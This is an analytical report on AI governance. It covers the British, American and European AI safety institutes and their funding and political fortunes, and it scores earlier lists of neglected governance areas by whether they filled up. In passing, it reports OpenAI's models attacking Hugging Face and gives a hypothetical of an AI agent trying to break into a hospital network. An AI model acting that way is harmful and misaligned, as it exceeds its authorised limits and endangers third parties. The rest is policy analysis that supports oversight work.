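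The institutes did less testing than their number suggests. Only Britain's had published substantial work on actual evaluations by then. The American institute had about a dozen staff and detailed plans. Japan's had ruled out doing its own research and development and intended to use other institutes' tests. Araujo and colleagues found too little public information about the Canadian and Singaporean institutes to say how they worked.

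Araujo and colleagues grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes together as small, technical government bodies that focus on the safety of advanced AI and have no power to regulate. In their view, an institute without regulatory power needs less bureaucracy, attracts less political conflict and can move faster. It can also use the threat of regulation to get companies to cooperate, since those that refuse may face stricter laws later.

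The European AI Office, which opened in early 2024, has a unit for AI safety and represents the European Union at meetings of the institutes, but unlike them it also enforces the AI Act. It started with €46.5 million in set-up funding, and McAleese put its staff at 50 in his 2025 headcount.

Governments agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to link their institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. The network lets its members share methods and run joint tests, but it has no authority over members or companies.

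### What the British institute produces

The British institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by July 2026 and had access agreements with the major frontier developers. Its testing software, Inspect, is free to use. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*.

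A 2026 evaluation shows how such tests can help a government. The AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were behind closed models, which people can use only through the developer. It tested leading models of both kinds on cyber abilities, then compared each open model's release date with those of earlier closed models that performed about as well. Two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

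A closed model's developer can refuse dangerous requests and ban users, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Suppose the institute finds that a closed model released in January can break into a common type of network. If the gap between closed and downloadable models holds, officials should expect a downloadable model of similar ability between May and August, and they would have until then to get the weakness fixed. Between the two estimates, the midpoint of the range fell from eight months to five and a half. The estimate relies on just two open models, so one unusually good or bad release could change it.

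The institute also pays for other people's research. In February 2026, its Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems do what their makers intend, announced 60 projects and said new partners had brought its total funding to £27 million.

### Britain drops the word "safety"

On 14 February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It also created a team to study criminal misuse of AI. In *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, Thian described this as a shift from building reliable and ethical AI to fighting crime and security threats.

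The institute's work seems to have changed less than its name. Chemical, biological and cyber misuse already came first on Hogarth's list of testing areas in February 2024. It also covered effects on society, models acting autonomously, and how well safeguards hold up. After the renaming, the institute still ran large experiments on how AI models persuade people, and the Alignment Project deals with the kind of risk that the word "safety" had suggested.

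The budget also rose. Araujo and colleagues gave the original funding as £100 million until 2030, which is about £14 million a year if spread evenly over seven years. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, put the current budget at about £66 million a year and said the institute had received £240 million in 2025. According to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government promised another £120 million in October 2026, which is nearly two years' spending at the current rate.

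### The American institute loses influence

The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. By November 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in regular funding in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A federal technology fund has lent it another $10 million over two years.

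| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Early funding | £100 million until 2030 | $10 million for 2024/25 |
| Latest funding | About £66 million a year, plus a promised £120 million | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years |
| Early staff | 23 technical researchers (February 2024) | About a dozen (October 2024) |
| Latest staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British total |
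| Power to regulate | None | None |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) says the British institute has almost six times as much money as the American one, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the British budget at about eight times the American one. Most of the difference between these estimates comes from the loan, which only Transformer counted.

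The American institute has lost more leadership and influence than money. In April 2026, the White House removed the institute's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House did so after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In May, the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June, the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models.

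That month, the Commerce Department also imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. Transformer reported that the institute had apparently tested the model days before it went offline and that Fall had received a briefing on its technical abilities, but that the tests seemed to have little influence on the decision. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders shaped the decision.

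Whittlestone and Clark had warned in 2021 that a government could easily set up a measurement body that had no connection to the right decision-makers and didn't produce the information they needed. They proposed building the first projects around a policy need that particular officials had already identified. The American institute seems to have had the information in this case, but it lacked the connection to decision-makers.

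Two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that the White House had asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since advisers close to the president have more influence but also more reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions.

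### Could a government empty the area again?

Political decisions filled this area within months, and in the United States they have partly emptied it just as fast. The institute still has money, and in July it still had some of the best technical staff in Washington and was testing frontier models. But within about three months it lost two directors and the right to publish. No law had to change, because no statute sets out what the institute must do.

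Araujo and colleagues had suggested that institutes would avoid some of the politics by staying out of regulation. The American institute had no regulatory powers, but the White House intervened anyway. Because the institute lacked these powers, officials could also ignore its tests without breaking any rule.

Some members of Congress want to make the institute harder to sideline. In June 2026, the House science committee approved a bill that would write it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop describes the vote as unanimous. The bill would provide $20 million a year, the most a spending ceiling allows, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored it, thinks the institute needs about $100 million. The president's science adviser has also said the institute could use more resources, partly because the experts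 it needs can earn much more in industry.

Britain's institute survived a change of governing party in 2024 and has grown a lot since, but its legal position is not much stronger. It is a directorate of DSIT, so ministers can reorganise it much as they created it. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, says it keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China but is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder. Ministers have supported it so far because it is useful to them, and a future minister who finds it less useful could withdraw that support.

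The European AI Office has the firmest legal basis, because the AI Act gives it tasks that ministers or commissioners can't cancel without changing the law. The office is part of the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Politicians could still leave the office short of staff, but developers would keep their legal duties.

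The international network changed more mildly. By the end of 2025, its members had renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety" and "institutes" and emphasises shared testing methods, which governments can discuss without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

An official decision can therefore take away an institute's influence in weeks. The other effects of the inflow take longer to undo. Researchers who learned to test models in London or Washington can take those skills to METR, Apollo or an AI company, and anyone can keep using Inspect whatever happens to the institute that wrote it.

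### Does every country need its own institute?

Araujo and colleagues reported that some analysts thought the institutes risked duplicating the work of existing bodies, such as those that develop technical standards. Duplication can arise even within one agency. NIST, which houses the American institute, had a separate programme that also planned to evaluate models.

Duplication between countries is a bigger concern, because testers already get too little time with new models. If ten governments each want to run the same biological weapons test on a model before its release, nine of those tests use up time and add little. Small institutes would also struggle to hire. Even the United States, which can offer jobs close to the AI companies, has trouble competing with their salaries, and most countries have less to offer.

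A government still has good reasons to employ its own experts, since a country that only reads British reports has no one in-house to advise it. Whittlestone and Clark expected in-house staff to be useful well beyond their official projects, because they could advise any department dealing with a fast-moving technology. Britain offers some evidence for this. Its institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation, according to Transformer, and Leung also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2026, the government made her the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to a new AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

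A second institute also provides some insurance. When Washington stopped its institute from publishing, London could still test American models. And testers differ in what they find: the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute discovered, and none from the American one. (The American institute may have reported some privately.)

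These arguments support different kinds of work. Advising ministers requires people who understand test results and know how their own government works, and each country needs a few of them. Designing and running frontier tests takes a large team with good access to models, and a handful of such teams could serve every country. On this view, Japan's plan to use other institutes' evaluations looks sensible for most countries. But a country that does this depends on the access those institutes get, which developers grant voluntarily in both the UK and the US.

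The United States is the clearest exception. Most of the leading developers are American, and Congress can impose duties on them that Britain would find hard to enforce. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that it would be good for the American government to be able to do what the British institute does, since the companies are American. Another skilled evaluator would probably add more in the United States than at a well-staffed British institute, if someone in power used the results.

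### What officials still can't see

Even a well-funded institute learns mainly what companies choose to show it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, recommends that governments protect employees who reveal problems and require developers to report safety incidents, hardware stocks and the capabilities of their models. This goes far beyond the 2021 proposal, which would have let officials see only what a customer could. The AI Act already requires some of these measures, including reports of serious incidents involving the most powerful models.

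The paper also says that work on how AI could cause a catastrophe is at an early stage and that benchmarks often miss important abilities. Officials could therefore receive every report they asked for and still not know which results should worry them. Without a duty to report, a company could train a catastrophically dangerous model before the government knew it existed.

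## Which other areas called neglected filled up, and which did not?

Compute governance, frontier model evaluation and AI safety institutes each went from a handful of people to a place in law or policy within a few years. They are a poor guide to how often neglected areas fill up, because they were picked as examples for having done so. The same three examples would exist whether 3 in 4 neglected areas filled up or 3 in 100.

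Avoiding this selection problem requires starting with lists that people wrote before they knew the outcome, then checking what happened to each item, including those that nobody talks about any more. Three such lists were written between June 2021 and early 2023.

### The three lists

*Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021) is the oldest list and comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose staff suggested topics for junior researchers. It contains 14 ideas, plus 4 more on computing power. Some would take a few months and others a whole PhD. Anderljung and Carlier did not claim that these were the top priorities, and each idea represents only the view of the person who wrote it.

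The second list is a forum post from early 2023. Its writer asked several AI governance professionals which areas were most important or neglected, and what kinds of people each area lacked. Five topics came up often: model evaluations, compute governance, information security, policies on publishing research and sharing models, and communication about extreme risks. The writer left some topics out on purpose and said the list probably gave too much weight to personal favourites.

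Rethink Priorities, a think tank, produced the third list for a survey in October and November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. In *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) report that they sent the survey to 229 people they had reason to believe were knowledgeable and received 107 responses. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which were more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project.

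The survey is the largest of the three lists but contributes the least here, because its public announcement does not name the 53 goals. They are in a separate folder with a policy on sharing its contents. One topic, incident reporting, is known because the guide *Incident reporting for AI safety* (Stein-Perlman and colleagues, 2023) points readers to the part of the survey that covers it.

### From 24 entries to 12 areas

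The lists supply 24 usable entries: 18 from 2021, 5 from 2023 and 1 from the survey. Six of the 2021 entries are hard to score. Four are historical or theoretical questions about Cold War nuclear strategists, past fears of nanotechnology, technology bubbles and strategic-trade theory. The fifth is about whether other places will copy California's AI rules, and the sixth is about economic inequality rather than catastrophe. Leaving out these six and merging overlapping entries gives 12 areas.

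The test is the same as for the three main cases: whether an area has organisations, funding, a place in law or company policy, and paid jobs. An area with all four has filled up, one with two or three has partly filled, and one with fewer is still thin.

| Area | When named | Situation then | Situation in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | June 2021, early 2023 | Detailed research at CSET; some chips already controlled | Broad US controls; specialists at several think tanks | Filled |
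| Oversight by chip and cloud companies | June 2021, early 2023 | Proposals, many unpublished | US licensing and record-keeping rules for some foreign customers; little oversight at home | Partly filled |
| Public computing power for researchers | June 2021 | US law had created a task force; Britain and the EU were considering schemes | Publicly funded programmes with their own machines and staff | Filled |
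| Company self-governance | June 2021 | Ethics boards and published principles | Safety policies at leading developers; paid staff inside and outside them | Filled |
| Frontier model evaluation | Early 2023 | One small specialist team | Several organisations, large grants, duties in EU law | Filled |
| Security of model weights | Early 2023 | Few security specialists focused on catastrophic risk | EU legal duty, company standards, specialist jobs | Filled |
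| Communication about extreme risk | June 2021, early 2023 | Few public campaigns | Funded campaign groups with paid staff | Partly filled |
| Publication and model sharing | June 2021, early 2023 | A conference checklist; controlled access to GPT-3 | Access controls at many companies; no dedicated organisation or general law | Partly filled |
| Incident reporting | Late 2022 | Public databases; no known policy at a major AI company | EU legal duty; no agreed definition by mid-2025 | Partly filled |
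| Accidents involving military AI | June 2021 | Research at think tanks; existing military policies | Similar, with updated policies | Partly filled |
| AI in China's nuclear command | June 2021 | Very few experts | A statement by two presidents; no obvious dedicated organisation | Still thin |
| Mind-reading technology | June 2021 | Inaccurate early products | EU limits on emotion recognition; no obvious dedicated team | Still thin |

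Of the 12 areas, five (42%) filled up, five partly filled, and two are still thin. If the 12 were a random sample of neglected areas, the 95% confidence interval for the share that fills up would be about 19% to 68%. They are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Money was the hardest condition to check because the lists contain almost no information about budgets, and companies rarely disclose their spending on security or self-governance. The verdicts therefore depend more on organisations, jobs and rules.

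### Model security and publication policy

The writer of the 2023 post called only one of the five topics, information security, "very neglected". The writer worried that adversaries would try to steal information from AI companies, and that AI systems would help people hack and might eventually hack by themselves. A security professional had asked the writer to refer anyone who wanted to reduce existential risk and might be willing to learn security. In 2024 RAND set out five levels of security for model weights, the highest designed to withstand the most capable state attackers. Anthropic put a stricter security standard into effect for a new model in May 2025. The EU's AI Act now requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect both the models and the hardware they run on. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the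 European Commission's guidelines also count a serious cybersecurity breach of such a model as a serious incident. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission is the only enforcer and says it will base its enforcement on them. These measures don't show that companies can keep out a determined government, and controls against thieves don't necessarily stop a model from attacking someone else, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July 2026.

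Publication policy got attention earlier than security but attracted much less organised work. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their research. For 2021 it replaced this with a checklist asking whether the paper discussed possible harms, and authors could answer no. Toby Shevlane, who suggested the topic to Anderljung and Carlier, wanted someone to find out whether the organisers had weakened the requirement and whether criticism from researchers had threatened it. The 2023 post asked for people from biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology, where researchers often have to decide whether publishing a result is too dangerous. No dedicated organisation or general law followed. Companies did become more secretive, which was part of what some advocates wanted, and OpenAI released few technical details of GPT-4 in 2023, but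 commercial rivalry is enough to explain much of that.

Model sharing makes the verdict on publication policy less clear. Shevlane's second idea on the 2021 list was what he called "structured capability access". A developer keeps the model on its own computers and controls how customers interact with it, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. The controls have to prevent dangerous uses and stop customers from modifying or copying the model. He suggested learning from laboratories that print DNA to order and screen the requests.

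Many AI companies now restrict access in roughly this way and employ people to run the restrictions, so the area has partly filled. But each developer decides whether to impose them, and the best downloadable models are only months behind the closed ones.

### Communication about extreme risk

The 2021 list included Ben Garfinkel's proposal to collect the simple ideas about AI that circulate in different communities. Examples were "data is the new oil" in policy circles and, among people worried about catastrophe, "paperclippers", imagined AI systems that pursue a trivial goal such as making paperclips at everyone's expense. Garfinkel thought the collection would help people see which messages about AI governance might be useful and which were misleading.

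By early 2023, the need was more practical. The forum post listed good writers and podcasters, people who had explained technical subjects to policymakers, and people who could judge which ideas were worth spreading. There were few public campaigns on AI governance at the time, but that began to change the same year, partly because of an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.

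Communication now has organisations, funding and jobs. The only condition for "filled" that it doesn't meet is having a place in law or company policy, and that condition suits it badly. Dropping the condition would raise the number of filled areas from five to six.

Campaigning also grew less than research did. One advocate later estimated that AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate, and listed eleven policy ideas that nobody was presenting to decision-makers. So communicators who can explain a draft law to a legislator may be much harder to find than those who can explain AI risk to the public, though the 2023 post put both under one heading.

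### Incident reporting

An incident report is a notice to a regulator, other companies or the public that an AI system has caused harm or nearly did. In July 2023, Stein-Perlman and colleagues knew of no major AI company with a policy on reporting incidents, although one of the group had heard that some companies tracked incidents internally. Volunteers and researchers already ran several public incident databases. Anyone could submit incidents to the best known, the AI Incident Database, and experts checked the submissions.

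Stein-Perlman and colleagues cite a survey of experts in which 96% of 51 respondents agreed that companies should report accidents and near misses to governments and to one another. They also quote an explanation that companies rarely did so because the company reporting an incident bears the embarrassment while everyone else benefits.

The United States came closest to a national reporting duty with President Biden's short-lived executive order, which required reports about models, not accidents. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), developers of the largest models had to tell the government about the models' training, who possessed the weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The general threshold was 10^26 training operations, but it was 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences.

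The European Union went further by requiring reports of serious incidents, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025. Its own working definition includes near misses. Under a definition limited to actual harm, a developer would have nothing to report if a firewall stopped its AI agent from breaking into a hospital's network, even though other developers might badly want to know about the attempt.

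Incident reporting has only partly filled. There is a legal duty to report incidents, and the literature supports reporting, but its basic design is still unsettled. Stein-Perlman and colleagues collected conflicting advice on near misses. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy proposed that governments require reports of some near misses and keep many of them confidential. Kris Shrishak, a technology researcher, thought these reports should be voluntary, because they take effort and people are more likely to be frank when given confidentiality and limited immunity from fines. Settling this would take people who know how aviation or medicine handles such reports.

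### Public money and company promises

Public computing power and company self-governance both filled up, but neither was an empty field in 2021.

Anderljung and Carlier noted that the US Congress had already ordered a task force to consider a national research cloud, and that Britain and the EU were looking at similar schemes. Anderljung expected governments to go ahead, but he asked whether they should, and why they would give academics computing time instead of money to spend as they liked. Computing time could make sense because buying in bulk is cheaper and universities can make it hard for researchers to buy expensive computing. But academics need citations, and hiring another researcher might produce more of them. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024, and Britain opened a large public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, in Bristol in 2025. Governments wanted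 these machines mostly for science and economic growth, so although safety researchers can use them, they had little to do with the scale of what was built.

Self-governance in 2021 meant bodies such as Google's short-lived AI advisory board and the ethics principles many companies had published. Alex Lintz suggested studying whether promises like these lead to regulation or help companies avoid it, as the tobacco industry did for years by obscuring the link between cigarettes and cancer. Companies have since adopted policies that tie their precautions to test results, which has made self-governance a larger and more technical job. Lintz's question remains open, since the EU now has binding rules while Anthropic has weakened its pledge to pause.

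### Areas that stayed small

Oversight by chip and cloud companies has filled up unevenly. Anderljung wanted cloud providers to check who their customers were, and perhaps to limit each customer's computing power. He worried that customers would switch providers. When Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in 2021, Parler was offline for only about a month before it found another provider. The American rule of November 2026 makes it harder for Chinese customers to avoid oversight this way, because it applies wherever the data centre is, but American developers who rent chips in the United States face no comparable check.

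Jeffrey Ding contributed two military topics to the 2021 list. One was accidents in which software works as designed but people misread it. In 1988 the US Navy ship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Investigators found that the ship's combat system had performed flawlessly, but it displayed key information on smaller screens that the crew had to call up during a crisis. The US military had a policy on autonomous weapons long before Ding wrote, and updated it in January 2023. *List of lists of government AI policy ideas*, a forum post last updated in July 2023, points to work on military AI at CSET and the Center for a New American Security. It is fair to call this area partly filled in 2026, but it would have been nearly as fair in 2021, so the label is weak evidence that more work entered the area in between.

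Ding's other topic was how AI might affect China's control of its nuclear weapons. One scholar he cites says American analysts worry mainly about false alarms, while Chinese analysts worry more about missing a real attack. Another thinks Chinese forces put more weight on preventing unauthorised use. Which view is right affects how dangerous an AI warning system would be, because a system tuned to miss nothing will raise more false alarms. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement created no organisation or jobs. The work requires reading Chinese and understanding nuclear command systems. Few experts on such systems were left, a foundation officer told Ding, and a newcomer can't fix that shortage quickly.

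Mind-reading technology was the most speculative idea on the list. Anderljung thought that reliable lie detection could help rival states trust each other's promises, or help a dictatorship find every dissenter, but he knew of no impressive technology at the time. The AI Act now bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, which addresses the crude products he described. This area may be empty because reliable mind-reading technology does not exist yet, so the lack of work on it is not a sign of opportunity.

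International agreements are missing from both the 2021 list and the 2023 post, so they are not included in the count. But *List of lists of government AI policy ideas* called them "particularly important and neglected" in 2023. More people have discussed them since, but no treaty limits the training of frontier models.

### How much the share depends on the method

The verdicts on model security and public computing may be too generous, because outsiders can't easily see how many people companies employ to protect weights, and the American computing scheme began only as a pilot. The verdicts on communication and incident reporting may be too strict. Depending on how these four cases are judged, 3 to 7 of the 12 areas filled up (25% to 58%).

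Different choices about what to count also move the figure:

| What is counted | Filled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 areas | 5 | 42% |
| Without the compute governance and evaluation areas | 3 of 9 | 33% |
| With the six omitted entries added, assuming none filled | 5 of 18 | 28% |
| Areas on the 2021 list only | 3 of 9 | 33% |
| Topics in the 2023 post only | 3 of 5 | 60% |

The second row best addresses the selection problem because it removes the areas already picked for their success. A third of the remaining areas filled up. The assumption in the third row is harsh, since American states have passed AI laws and many economists now study AI and inequality.

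The gap between the last two rows probably reflects how people made the lists. Anderljung and Carlier asked individuals what they would like someone to study, and some named odd interests that few others shared. The 2023 writer recorded topics that professionals repeatedly raised in conversation. A topic that many professionals mention already has some momentum, and by early 2023 ChatGPT had been public for a few months. With only nine and five cases, though, chance could also explain the difference.

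More fundamentally, the lists mix neglected areas with areas that were merely important. Anderljung and Carlier said that researchers had explored China's access to chips in "by far the greatest detail" of any compute topic, so counting it as a neglected area that filled up is generous. Model security is the only one of the 12 whose proposer plainly said it was very neglected, and one case isn't enough to estimate how often neglected areas fill up.

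The lists also record too little about how much work was already under way in each area. *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, a later review that Rethink Priorities commissioned, names the organisations already working on each of its project ideas. If the earlier lists had done that, it would be much easier to tell which areas grew and which were already partly filled.

Even a perfect count of listed areas would miss any that nobody thought to list. The 18 ideas from June 2021 do not include model evaluations. Neither that list nor the 2023 post includes government testing institutes, although Britain began building one within months of the post.

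## What drove the inflows?

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 can't be the whole explanation for the influx into AI governance. Britain announced its AI taskforce five months after the release, but the United States had restricted sales of AI chips to China almost eight weeks before it, and Beth Barnes had been looking for people to test models since at least September.

Five other factors may have driven the inflows: rivalry between states, philanthropic money, people who had trained before the jobs existed, tasks that technical newcomers could start easily, and paid work created by laws or company policies.

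### Four dates for each area

An event cannot have caused anything that happened before it, so putting the dates side by side rules out some explanations.

| | Compute governance | Frontier model evaluation | AI safety institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First claim of neglect | 2021 (Heim, on measuring compute) | September 2022 (Barnes, on her own vacancies) | None found |
| First large funding | 2019 (Open Philanthropy's grant to CSET) | 2023–2024 (Apollo's start-up grant, then about $17 million for METR) | April 2023 (£100 million from the British government) |
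| Outside shock | Rivalry with China, from April 2018 | ChatGPT and GPT-4, November 2022 to March 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4, November 2022 to March 2023 |
| Visible rise in staff | Some time between 2023 and 2025 | From 4 or 5 people in September 2022 to 20 at METR in early 2024 | From 1 researcher in June 2023 to 23 in February 2024 |

Dating the money for compute governance to 2019 is generous, because chips were only one of CSET's subjects. A stricter reader might choose April 2025, when the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which has a compute governance team, received $11.5 million over two years. The figure comes from *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* (2025), by Good Ventures, the main funder behind Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The 2019 date puts the money two years before the claim of neglect, while the 2025 date puts it after both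 the export controls and ChatGPT.

Model evaluation is the only area where a public claim of neglect came before both the shock and the large grants, and that claim was made in a job advertisement. Britain's institute got funding and then staff within 15 months of the shock, without anyone having called the area neglected.

### The shock of 2022 and 2023

The public shock came from a series of events between March and May 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

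*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate, notes that much media attention after ChatGPT went to long-term risks and human extinction, and that AI researchers such as Timnit Gebru strongly criticised this focus. According to earlier research it cites, in Britain and Canada, at least, national media are often the most important influence on what the public thinks about, but editors and politicians influence one another. So some of the coverage was probably a result of political interest in AI as well as a cause of it.

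The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT, though the study describes the Commission as moving swiftly in response to these debates. The extra duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which matter most here, came after ChatGPT. So in Europe the shock changed a law that was already on its way, while in Britain it seems to have created something new. The British government announced its taskforce less than six weeks after GPT-4 and named it after "foundation models", the type of model that ChatGPT runs on.

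Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that there was less political appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023. California's governor vetoed a safety bill, the US Senate's AI forums produced no meaningful legislation, and an organised lobby against safety regulation appeared. Berger had not predicted so much opposition and wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, thought the opportunity had been too small for the ambitions of the groups trying to use it.

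One reason may be that ChatGPT was an unusual shock, in that it drew enormous attention without hurting many people. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, the events that open the way to new rules are rare, highly visible shocks that concentrate harm, such as the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which governments rewrote banking regulation. Berger also thought that the lack of large public harms helped explain the opposition.

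### Why it helps to have a proposal ready

John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied how the US government decides what to work on, offered a way to think about such moments. He described three "streams" that flow through a government mostly independently of one another:

- **Problems:** the conditions that officials and the public have come to see as needing action.
- **Policies:** the proposals that specialists develop and refine, often for years, whether or not anyone is asking for them.
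- **Politics:** the mood of the public, the results of elections and the balance of power.

Policy changes when problems, proposals and politics come together. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window, and it closes quickly. Somebody usually has to connect a proposal to a problem politicians are worried about, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs.

In the three areas, governments often adopted ideas for reasons their inventors did not share, which fits Kingdon's account of solutions that exist before the problem they are used to solve. Safety researchers wanted to track chips to verify rules about training runs, whereas Congress wanted to stop smugglers. Britain's testing body came out of a growth policy.

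A small group already working on a subject can matter even when a shock draws most people into it. In July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting by developers, and ways to enforce the standards. Its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and several think tanks and universities, and they had discussed a draft at a workshop. The six lead authors included Jess Whittlestone, who had co-written the 2021 proposal for government monitoring, and Jade Leung, who soon afterwards joined Britain's AI Safety Institute. People new to the subject could hardly have assembled that group and agreed on a text in four months.

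A rough calculation shows what preparation might be worth. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a window opens within ten years. If it opens and no good proposal exists, the government has a 10% chance of adopting a good rule anyway. With a proposal ready, the chance is 40%. Preparing the proposal then adds

0.3 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.09

or nine percentage points to the chance of a good rule. If there was a 50% chance that somebody else would have prepared an equally good proposal, the gain falls to four and a half points. The people who arrive after the window has closed add nothing to it, however many they are, though they may be in time for the next one. This is a different picture from the logarithmic model, in which it makes no difference when somebody does the work.

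Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from around the end of 2020, opens with an example of this kind. As the Soviet Union collapsed, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, and the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the danger that some of them would reach terrorists or hostile states. Ash Carter, who co-wrote its report, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar in November 1991. Nunn recalled that the report had an "astounding effect", and that he and Lugar built a consensus among senators in three or four weeks. The programme they created had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013.

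But a footnote to the same post cites Carter's own account, which says the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he briefed them. The foundations may have improved the law or sped it up, but it is much less clear that they made it happen.

One weakness of Kingdon's account is that almost any outcome can be made to fit it afterwards. When California's governor vetoed a finished bill on a recognised problem in 2024, one could say that the politics had not been right, but nobody had a way to measure that beforehand. A policy window can also help people who prepared for it with aims other than safety. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, apply Kingdon's framework to the same events and argue that the spread of generative AI has further concentrated power in the largest technology companies, which also had people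 and proposals ready.

### Why Open Philanthropy could not spend faster

Open Philanthropy wanted to fund more preparation before 2022 but did not manage to. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its AI governance grants, wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that since the grants began in about 2015, Open Philanthropy had struggled to find enough projects that promised sufficient benefit per dollar.

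He blamed the shortage of people first. Very few people anywhere were longtermists, who give great moral weight to the long-term future, and fewer still had the interests and skills for AI governance. His estimate started from about 6,500 active effective altruists, of whom 40% in one survey had put the long-term future first. That gives about 2,600 people in the world, in every profession. (For comparison, he noted that the United States had about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters.)

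Donors can get around this by paying people who have other motives, and most of the governance grants did go to such people. But the donor then has to know what to ask for, and Muehlhauser did not think Open Philanthropy knew. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field, and they disagreed about most things, including whether faster AI progress would make a catastrophe more or less likely.

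Disagreement of this sort is expensive, and *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* shows why with an example. Take a $1 million grant that has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is

(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units

which is one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose that the goal itself might be a mistake, so that the grant has a 40% chance of achieving nothing, a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm and the same 40% chance of doing good:

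(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units

Each unit now costs $50,000. The grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, but it is half as cost-effective, so a donor with a high standard will often turn it down.

Research could settle which goals were worth pursuing, but Muehlhauser found it difficult to define projects that would answer that question if the researchers did not share the longtermist perspective. The three bottlenecks therefore reinforced one another. There were too few longtermists to do the work, other researchers needed clear goals, and identifying those goals required longtermists.

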